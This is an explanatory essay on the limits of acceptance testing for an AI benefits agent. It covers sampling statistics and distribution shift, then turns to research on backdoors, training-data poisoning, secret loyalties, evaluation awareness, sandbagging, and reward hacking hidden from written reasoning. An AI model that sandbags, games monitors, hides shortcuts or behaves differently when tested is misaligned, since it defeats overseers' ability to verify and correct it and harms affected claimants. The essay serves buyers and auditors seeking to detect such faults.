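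4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that few AI liability cases have yet reached the courts. There may be no judgment anywhere on whether an untested disposition in a model's weights is a defect that existed at acceptance, so a lawyer arguing the point for the agency would probably start from the decisions on clutches and metal fatigue.

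## How much can an acceptance test show?

Before accepting its agent, the benefits agency ran it on 3,000 cases and saw no serious error. When the October refusals are discovered, the seller will argue that a proper test would have caught them, and the agency will argue that no reasonable test could have. The dispute is partly statistical. A clean run of 3,000 cases is strong evidence against common faults but weak evidence against rare ones, and it applies only to cases like those tested.

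### What a clean run rules out

Suppose the agent makes a serious error on a proportion p of claims, and the agency picks its test cases at random from the kind of claims it will later receive. Each case then passes with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent of one another, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. (The formula also assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it will in use, which may be false for a model that can recognise a test.)

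For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 claims, p is 0.0001, and a test of 3,000 cases passes with probability 0.9999^3000, or about 74 per cent. The agency would therefore probably accept an agent that goes on to make about 100 serious errors a year. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, the agency would need to test 29,956 cases, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). Kaur works for the research arm of a security vendor, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

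The agency can also start from the clean result and ask how bad the agent could still be. The usual answer is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 clean cases the limit is one in 1,000, or about 1,000 serious errors in a million claims. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the agent may make no serious errors at all. One serious error in the 3,000 cases would have raised the limit to nearly 1,600 in a million.

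| Clean cases | Serious errors still possible in a million claims | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Chance of missing a 1-in-5,000 fault | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 55% | 74% |
| 15,000 | 200 | under 0.1% | 5% | 22% |
| 30,000 | 100 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% |

People with a pension, a disability and a period of residence abroad make perhaps 200 of the agency's million claims, or one in 5,000. A random test of 3,000 claims has a 55 per cent chance of including none of them. If the agent wrongly refuses only 30 per cent of such people, the chance that the test misses the defect rises to about 84 per cent.

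Kaur assesses how far a clean run should change the agency's mind by comparing two possible agents, one of which errs half as often as the other. Suppose the agency can't tell whether its agent errs on one claim in 1,000 or one in 2,000. A clean run of 3,000 claims is about 4.5 times as likely from the better agent, so the odds in its favour rise by that factor. If the choice is between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the same run raises the odds by a factor of only 1.16, and the agency learns almost nothing.

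Kaur also derives how much evidence a buyer needs from how bad a mistake would be. If accepting a bad system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the buyer starts from even odds, a clean run must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 9,204 cases for a fault rate of one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000.

These figures are too optimistic if many of the test cases are variants of one another. Suppose the agency's staff wrote 300 basic claims and made ten versions of each by changing names and amounts. An agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others correctly too, so the 3,000 cases provide less information than 3,000 separate claims. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 cases provide about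 as much information as 1,580 separate claims, and the limit rises to about 1,900 errors in a million. Kaur notes that this is only an approximation, but any positive correlation makes an error-free test more likely to happen by luck.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

A buyer can list the known faults and make the seller repair them, but latent defects are not on the list, so it would help to estimate how many kinds of failure the test has missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. A classic estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals caught. If 3,000 test claims produced 60 kinds of minor error that each appeared only once, the next claim would have about a 2 per cent chance of revealing a new kind.

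That estimate assumes that the tester fixed the number of cases in advance. Buyers tend to look at the results as they arrive and stop when they feel satisfied, which makes it easier to stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that stays valid however often the tester looks. An imaginary gambler bets, at every test, that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a chosen limit. The gambler wins a little when a test reveals nothing new and loses when it reveals a new kind of failure. Testing can stop when the gambler has about 20 times the starting stake, because luck would produce that much at most 5 per cent of the time if the chance of a new kind of failure were not yet below the limit.

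Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of programmers working with coding agents, which contained 538 categories of failure. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance that a session would reveal a new kind of failure had fallen below 10 per cent, which is a lot of testing for a modest guarantee. When an AI model labelled most of the failures, the method needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

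A contract could use such a limit as an acceptance criterion, alongside the error rate. However, the limit would treat all failures alike, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can bound the harm from an extremely rare and extremely damaging failure.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

If 30,000 tests are too expensive, the agency might try to learn more from each one. An ordinary test records only whether an answer was good or bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the probability that a model would answer each question badly. One question could have a probability of one in a million and another one in 1,000. Even if neither has produced a bad answer yet, the agency can already see from the estimates that the second is more dangerous.

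They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of questions. Their method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores. It then fits a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of their rarity, and extends the line to the number of questions expected in use. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on that company's models with questions that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. Of the forecasts about misuse, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value.

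A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a contract, since a forecast of one in 1,000 would count as a success even if the true figure was one in 100. The line is also based on only ten questions, and the team assumed that later questions would be of the same kind as the tested ones.

Measuring small probabilities also takes a lot of computation, because it can mean asking the same question thousands of times. To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make a deliberately unsafe version that often gives bad answers. They then sampled from that version and weighted each bad answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling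 needed 10 to 20 times as many samples for similar accuracy.

Their results also show that a single try can reveal little. When given each of 313 harmful requests once, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When given each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer also rose with rewording, from less than one in a million to 19 per cent under the worst of 25 innocent-looking versions. A benefits agent that handles a claim correctly once might mishandle the same claim when another applicant words it differently.

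The shortcut requires the model's weights, so an agency that only rents access to a hosted model can't use it. The seller or developer could use it, and a contract could require them to try. They would have to adapt it first, because these experiments looked at harmful answers, flattery and invented facts from small models, not wrongful refusals of benefits.

### When the test cases do not resemble later claims

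All these methods depend on the test resembling later use, or differing from it in a known way. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the software's actual accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. Although both testers worked carefully, a contract that required 90 per cent accuracy would pass the software on the first test and fail it on the second.

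The testers could correct their results by weighting cats and dogs according to their real numbers, but weighting can't help with a group that is missing from the test. If all 3,000 test claims came from people who had never lived abroad, the result would set no limit on the error rate for people who had. Another 27,000 claims from the same source would tighten the limit for the first group to one in 10,000 and still set no limit for the second. Kaur points out more generally that a clean result on one population puts no upper bound on the failure rate in another, unless the testers know something about how the two are related.

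Wiesbrock proposes writing down the conditions in which the system will operate, with the probability of each, and drawing test cases from that description. Testers of ordinary software often instead choose a small set of cases that covers as many combinations of conditions as possible. This may be a good way to find faults, but Wiesbrock warns that it can't show how often the system will fail in use. The benefits agency probably needs both a random sample to measure the error rate and a collection of awkward cases to search for faults.

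The best source of random cases may be the agency's own archive. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They then used the rate of misbehaviour in the new answers to forecast the rate after release. Across several releases, the forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

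The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. It predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfectly realistic environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is a good reason to test the benefits agent with the agency's real databases and security settings instead of a cleaned-up copy.

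Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they beat that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed substantially. An agency automating a process for the first time has no previous model to compare with, so a replay of real cases is more useful to it.

Williams and colleagues also found that public conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave weaker forecasts than OpenAI's recent private data, which outsiders can't use. This disadvantage is smaller for a system with one narrow job, because the agency holds the past claims and the seller may not. Even a large archive will probably miss very rare failures. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

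### The model that created energy

Some faults stay hidden even if the test cases match later use perfectly, because the test measures the wrong things. The clearest example is in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026). Engineering firms often buy computer models of devices. The client gives the supplier a description of the device and some measurements, and accepts the model if it reproduces the measurements closely enough. Frochte and Schmidt gave the supplier's job to AI agents built on 16 language models. The agents had to assemble each device model from the standard parts of Modelica, a programming language for physical systems.

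The agents had to model five systems. Four were simulated: a weight on a spring with a damper, a sled on a spring, an electric motor with a flywheel, and a battery-powered drive train. The fifth was a real switching magnet, measured in a laboratory. Frochte and Schmidt checked the agents' work in several layers and graded each layer separately.

| Layer | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Conformance | Whether the model runs and uses only permitted parts |
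| Parameters | Whether quantities such as mass and resistance are close to their known values |
| Behaviour | Whether the model reproduces the measurements, with an error of at most about 1.4 times the measurement noise on the simulated systems |
| Physical invariant | Whether the power entering a motor equals the power leaving it, after losses and storage |
| Expert reading | Whether an engineer could adapt the magnet model to a new version of the device |

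They also compared each delivered file with the agent's report about it.

One model of the drive train easily passed the behaviour check. Its error never exceeded 1.03 times the noise, and it also passed five further experiments that the agent had never seen. But over the 20 seconds of the first experiment, the modelled motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and put out 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

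In a motor of this type, one constant determines both the voltage the motor generates as it turns and the torque it produces per unit of current. The agent had built the motor from separate blocks and fitted the constant separately for each use, obtaining 0.614 for the voltage and 1.158 for the torque. The current i follows the equation L(di/dt) = U − Ri − kω, where L is the inductance, U the battery voltage, R the resistance, k the voltage constant and ω the speed. If L, U, R and k are all too small by the same factor, the factor cancels and the current is unchanged. The speed is unchanged too, because the torque depends only on the current and the separately fitted torque constant.

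The acceptance test measured only current and speed, so a thousand more experiments of the same kind would still have passed. A single check of the power balance exposed the fault, and a data sheet giving the real battery voltage would also have revealed it.

The model failed the conformance check, but for an unrelated reason. The agent had written its own equation for the battery's charge. When Frochte and Schmidt replaced that equation with a permitted part, the model passed both the conformance check and the behavioural test, but it still created energy. It was the only one of 68 models with a motor to fail the power check, so the case shows that a model with such a fault can pass a behavioural test, but not that such faults are common.

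Some rules should hold for every claim a benefits agent decides. Changing a claimant's name should not change the decision. If the benefit is means-tested, higher savings should never increase the payment. The agency can run pairs of claims that differ in only one such fact and compare the results, without knowing the correct decision for either. Testers call this metamorphic testing. It can expose an agent that reaches the right answers for the wrong reasons, for example by treating a foreign surname as evidence of residence abroad.

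Frochte and Schmidt's other results give buyers reason to be wary of relying on the supplier's report. Among nine language models that could do the work, 58 attempts at the simulated systems failed. In 39 of these, the delivered model did not even fit the measurements the agent had used to build it. The agent reported a problem in 23 of the 39 but delivered the model anyway. The original instructions stated the noise level but not how close a fit the client required. In a follow-up on tasks where two of the agents had often failed this way, none of nine attempts succeeded under the original instructions, while 13 of 24 succeeded when the instructions stated a pass mark. A buyer can at least supply a pass mark at no cost, although many agents also needed a better method.

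### What inspection is reasonable for an AI buyer?

*FAR Overhaul* bases the amount of inspection on what the government is buying. Under section 46.203, simple measurements of the finished product are enough for a non-complex item, but a complex item also needs checks during production because not all of its qualities are visible at the end. An application is critical if failure could injure personnel or jeopardise a vital agency mission. A benefits agent is surely complex, and an agency whose main job is paying benefits could hardly deny that the application is critical. For such items, the contract should require a recognised quality system covering matters such as design and testing.

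This classification gives each side an argument. The agency can argue that a test of the finished agent could never have revealed every fault, so a fault the test missed is more likely to be latent. The seller can answer that, under the same rule, the agency was supposed to look beyond the finished agent, at the training data, the earlier test results and the seller's controls. If the agency never asked for them, a board might hold that its inspection was inadequate.

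The agency has a better reply if it bought a commercial product. Section 46.202-1 requires the government to rely on the seller's existing quality system instead of doing its own inspection before the seller presents the product, unless inspection during production is customary in that market. It would be hard to call an agency unreasonable merely for following this rule, though it would still need to test the agent sensibly on delivery.

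Cost matters as well. When a contracting officer decides whether the government should do its own testing, *FAR Overhaul* requires the officer to consider the intended use, the potential losses, the likelihood that the seller will correct defects without a dispute, and the cost of detailed inspection. A board would probably find the same factors relevant to whether a defect was latent, although they are not the legal test.

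If checking one answer costs $20, a test of 3,000 cases costs $60,000 and one of 30,000 costs $600,000. The larger test raises the chance of finding a one-in-10,000 fault from 26 to 95 per cent, for an extra $540,000. If the agency puts the chance that the agent has such a fault at one in five, the extra testing makes financial sense when the fault would cost more than about $3.9 million. Reviewing the old decisions alone could cost $6 million, so the seller could say that the agency should have paid for the larger test. If the chance is only one in ten, the break-even loss rises to about $7.8 million and the smaller test looks reasonable. Neither side can prove which estimate was right on 1 March.

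By the same arithmetic, a random sample of 100 of the 11,967 bolts in *Kaminer Construction* would have missed all 16 undersized ones about 87 per cent of the time. This makes sense of the board's ruling that the defect was latent, although the board did not reason this way.

A seller will prefer to argue that the agency needed only a few well-chosen cases. If the agent wrongly refuses 30 per cent of people with a pension, a disability and residence abroad, ten test claims from such people would reveal the fault 97 per cent of the time, for $200. But the agency did not know before March, as it did after October, which combination to test. A claim form with 50 yes-or-no questions has 19,600 combinations of three "yes" answers. One test claim can cover many of them, so a skilled tester would not need 19,600 claims, but might still need to try each combination several times because the agent's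 answers are partly random. The seller's argument is stronger if the agency's own staff already found foreign residence difficult, since people commonly test the cases they know to be hard.

What a board can expect of a buyer also depends on the buyer's expertise and access. A national tax authority with its own machine-learning team resembles the government in *Herley*, which had a metal-testing laboratory, while a small town that buys the same agent does not. *FAR Overhaul* provides for the government to perform specialised tests itself when suppliers ordinarily lack the equipment, as with ballistic tests of ammunition. With AI, the supplier is often the one able to run such tests, because the developer has the weights and the computing power. It is reasonable for a customer using a hosted model not to test an unsafe version of it if the customer cannot make one. The customer could still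 have asked the seller for the results of such tests, and a refusal would be good evidence that the customer could not have found the defect.

### Better tools can turn latent defects into patent ones

The standard of reasonable inspection rises as tools improve. A large share of websites run on PHP, a programming language whose source code is public, so any buyer of such a website could in principle pay someone to read that code.

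Suppose a city accepted a website in 2023, and an AI-assisted audit later revealed a critical flaw that was already in PHP at the time. Few people would expect a city to audit the programming language its website runs on, so the flaw was probably latent. Now suppose that by 2028 an AI audit costs a few hundred dollars and most buyers run one. If a city skips the audit and later discovers a similar flaw, the seller may argue that the flaw was not latent because the city could easily have tested for it, like the government in *Herley*, which had a laboratory at hand.

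It is fair to judge the inspection as of the date of acceptance, because a buyer can't use a tool that doesn't yet exist. But between a tool's first successful use and its general adoption, lawyers will be able to argue either way about whether the buyer should have used it. An agency that accepts an AI system in that period is safer if it runs the new tool or records why it didn't.

AI tools may change the testing of AI agents more slowly than the testing of ordinary code. An auditor can identify the faulty lines in a program but not the faulty weights in a model. A second model could generate thousands of unusual claims at little cost, but the agency would still need a caseworker to decide the right answers. To reduce disputes, the parties can list in the contract the tests and tools the agency will use, and agree that any defect these would not reveal counts as latent. The standard federal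 supply clause allows such a term.

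## Can a buyer find behaviour that a system hides during tests?

The calculations for clean test runs assume that the agent treats test claims as it will treat real ones, but some systems don't. A model may behave well only when its input looks like a test, or misbehave only when its input contains a signal that no tester would think to include. The benefits agency could then test 30,000 claims instead of 3,000 and learn almost nothing more about the fault.

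Hidden behaviour can enter a model in three ways. The seller, or a dishonest employee, can plant it, for example so that the agent approves any claim with a certain pattern of digits in the rent. An outsider can plant it by publishing documents that the developer will collect as training data. It can also arise unintentionally in training, perhaps because the developer rewarded the agent for closing cases and penalised skipped checks only when a monitor detected them.

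An ordinary error, such as misreading a foreign address, happens whether or not anyone is testing, so a random sample of claims reveals it at about the rate at which it occurs in use. By changing only the suspected cue, the agency can sometimes tell such an error from behaviour that the system hides during tests. It could run the same 500 claims twice, once marked as a test and once through the normal intake system. If the system skips the document check on 2 per cent of the marked claims and 15 per cent of the others, the claims themselves can't explain the gap. This method works only for cues that the agency can guess.

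### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model give a chosen answer when its input contains a particular signal, called a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on applications it kept back, and the model is accurate. But the company can sell customers advice on changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model always approves the loan.

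"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a dishonest seller can add a hidden backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A buyer who sees only outputs and lacks the secret key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. This holds even if the buyer can query both versions, which real buyers can't do. Someone who has seen several triggered inputs still can't feasibly make a new one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as people do when they trust a signed software update.

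"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves that a seller can hide a backdoor from a buyer that has the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model, those based on "random Fourier features" and neural networks with a single hidden layer. No efficient algorithm can detect these backdoors, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are, though cryptographers rely on similar assumptions. The proof does not extend to the much larger networks behind language models.

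A buyer that can only run tests has almost no way around the result on outputs. Testing more cases doesn't help, because ordinary claims practically never contain the trigger unless someone includes it on purpose. The result does not show that sellers plant such backdoors, and tests might well reveal a clumsier one. The result also helps the agency legally, because a fault that no feasible test could reveal should count as latent on any sensible view of reasonable inspection.

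If the agency kept the claim that triggered the fault, it could replay that claim to show that the fault existed at acceptance. Proving that somebody planted the fault is harder, because models that nobody has tampered with also change their answers after tiny changes to an input. The latent-defect rule doesn't require that proof, although intent may matter in deciding whether the seller concealed the defect.

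A buyer can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training does not reliably do this, because the signature-based backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues designed can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the buyer knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) later showed that a buyer can remove some undetectable backdoors using only the model's outputs, if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure.

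Suppose, for example, that a housing payment is exactly half the rent, and the agency fears that a rent of £600 would trigger hidden behaviour. It picks a random figure, such as £237, asks the model for the payments on £837 and £237, and subtracts the second from the first. This gives £418.50 − £118.50 = £300, the payment on £600, without showing the model the £600 figure. Deciding whether someone is disabled involves no such arithmetic, so this defence would protect only a small part of the agent's work.

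### Faults planted through training data

An outsider needs few documents to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A developer therefore can't assume that a huge training set reduces the risk, and a seller that rents the developer's model may not know about a backdoor in it.

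Backdoors planted by poisoning training data are easier to investigate than those a seller can build. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned examples (the answers the training data gives for them). The procedure that trains the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples is also a method for learning the trigger, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can use it too. If the trigger is too complicated to learn this way, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

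The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and often has none until the backdoor has caused harm. The method would therefore help the benefits agency more in October than in March. After collecting enough affected claims, the agency could ask the developer to work out what those claims have in common and then look for other victims. Kaneko's proof does not cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the randomness used in training, so it is consistent with Goldwasser's results.

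Much of this work follows *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors in language models and found that standard safety training did not remove them. Training the models on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour could hide it instead. Other researchers then detected these models with probes, simple statistical classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that nobody yet knows whether probes would work on models trained to resist them.

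Lamerton and Roger planted a hidden loyalty to a politician in several models and tried to find it from outputs alone. Five standard techniques never revealed it when the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured. When the auditor knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on one model and less often on the others. Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model rated a sample of the training conversations for signs of trouble and identified planted examples even when they made up about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations.

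### Behaviour that nobody intended

Training can also produce conditional behaviour by accident. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

Suppose that an agent earns one point for completing a task and loses two points if a monitor catches it breaking the rules. It completes 60 per cent of tasks if it follows the rules and 90 per cent if it breaks them. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, breaking the rules earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, against 0.6 for following them, so training favours violations. Following the rules earns more only if the monitor catches more than 15 per cent of violations.

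Developers also train models separately to follow safety rules. Baum argues that if a model can distinguish this safety training from its task training, it may learn to follow the rules only in the safety training setting. An acceptance test could resemble safety training more closely than daily work at a benefits office. The agent would then check every document during the test and skip some afterwards, even though nobody at the seller had planned it.

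This is an argument about incentives, and the experimental evidence for accidental misbehaviour is uneven. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on its coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to reproduce the effect with openly available models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports that the models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs.

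The ability to recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is better documented. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from mentioning it and from acting on it. Leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use much more often than chance. Probes can also detect the difference in a model's internal activity, even when the model writes nothing about being tested.

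A buyer cares most about whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested, but developers mostly measure whether it mentions being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), developers typically measure this for their system cards (published reports on a model's tests) by using a second model to search the written reasoning for such remarks. A low count can mean that the model didn't recognise the tests, or that it recognised them but didn't mention it.

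The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which inserting remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models had little effect on their answers. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In a third experiment, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning a test. A buyer therefore can't use the rate of such remarks in a system card to correct a test score.

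A study of 37 open-weight models found that they identified tests largely by format. As a simple precaution, the agency should send its test claims through the ordinary intake system, with the usual scanned attachments and spelling mistakes, rather than as a numbered list of questions.

### How well do expert searches work?

Researchers measure how well hidden behaviour can be found by planting some in a model and asking other people to look for it. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the team that failed could use the model only through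 an API, the interface through which customers send queries. The teams that succeeded had access to weights and training data. Because only one team was limited to the API, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill or luck.

In a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely admitted to. In each run, an AI investigator examined one version and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the version to continue.

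Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools, and one meant to steer the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. On the hardest models to audit, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Unlike the successful teams in the Marks study, the investigator in this experiment had no training data to read. Together with Lamerton and Roger's results, this contrast suggests that training data may be more useful to an auditor than weights alone. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

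In one of the 14 behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to people who claimed to be Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users from Anthropic. With this method, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions where it worked best. A buyer could at least test under several identities, some with no visible connection to the agency.

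Sandbagging is a different problem, in which a model conceals an ability by deliberately performing badly. A seller has little reason to want this in an acceptance test, because it may lose the sale if the result is weak. Sandbagging matters when the buyer wants assurance that a system *cannot* do something, such as break into other government databases.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested how well experts can detect behaviour that a model hides during tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models. Three were honest, and two sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on certain tests unless a hidden cue was present. Some of the five also had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had the models' weights and 160 hours of staff time to identify the sandbaggers, but could not train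 the models.

It classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered eight although it could reach the correct answer of 11, and the mistake looked like one a weaker model would honestly make.

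A buyer that followed this team's advice would have accepted a defective model and rejected three sound ones. Wrongful rejection is a breach of contract, so a buyer needs to be able to identify sound systems as well as defective ones.

The team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than a coin toss would get on average. Training on a single correct worked example of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the team itself ran out of time to try this on one of them. The same training also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The behaviour was therefore easier to remove than to detect. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only one team of detectors, and that naturally arising sandbagging could be easier or harder to find than theirs.

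### Why the written reasoning is an imperfect guide

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a buyer that can read it has another way to inspect them. The reasoning can help an evaluator tell a real limit on ability from a refusal or an apparent failure, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). It might also show the agency that the benefits agent plans to skip the bank statement because nobody checks.

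The absence of such a remark proves much less, because training can change what a model writes without improving what it does. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed the run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, and looked for "reward hacking", which means using a shortcut to get a high score instead of doing the task properly.

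Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

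An inspector who read every word of the reasoning would have found at most about 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and 64 at the end. The reasoning would also have looked much cleaner by then, so the inspector might have thought the model had improved.

A buyer can ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the written reasoning during training, and give the reasoning less weight if so. The buyer should also compare the reasoning with the agent's actions. If the log shows that the agent approved a claim without opening the bank statement, the agency can identify the failure even if the agent never mentions it in its reasoning. Google's figures depended on the same kind of comparison, because unmentioned shortcuts had to be found in the solutions before they could be counted.

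Buyers may also lack a way to measure how well a model can control what it writes. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

### What each kind of access can reveal

A company that runs another firm's model usually has access to more than the model's outputs, but not to its weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) consider this the most common position in practice in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. The company typically has logs, the model's standing instructions, the databases the model searched and a record of the tools it used. Some of the best evidence, such as the complete text the model received before a decision, may disappear within seconds unless the software saves it. If the seller hosts the entire benefits system, the agency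 may have only the decisions unless its contract gives it the logs.

Auditors call access to inputs and outputs "black-box" and access to the weights and internal activity "white-box". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation, source code and the ability to retrain the model. It reports that outsiders seldom get more than black-box access, and that even this is usually at the developer's discretion.

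Internal access helps more with some checks than with others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Both experiments used small classifiers, but they suggest that an agency worried that a system treats disabled claimants differently should first buy more test cases, while one that doubts whether a hosted service is returning the model's real answers has a stronger reason to ask for internal access.

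The table lists what a competent buyer could reasonably hope to find. In each row, the buyer also has the access described in the rows above.

| Access | Planted by the seller | Planted through training data | Arose in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Crude backdoors with a trigger that testers can guess | Crude backdoors with a trigger that testers can guess | Differences between obvious tests and realistic ones |
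| Logs, including any written reasoning | Wrong decisions after someone has used the trigger | Affected cases, which may help to identify the trigger | Skipped checks and shortcuts, including some that the reasoning leaves out |
| Weights | Some backdoors, but perhaps not the best hidden | The trigger, if the buyer has enough affected cases | Some hidden abilities and habits, with false alarms |
| Training records | Little, if the seller has falsified them | Often the planted examples themselves | Rewards and penalties that encouraged the behaviour |

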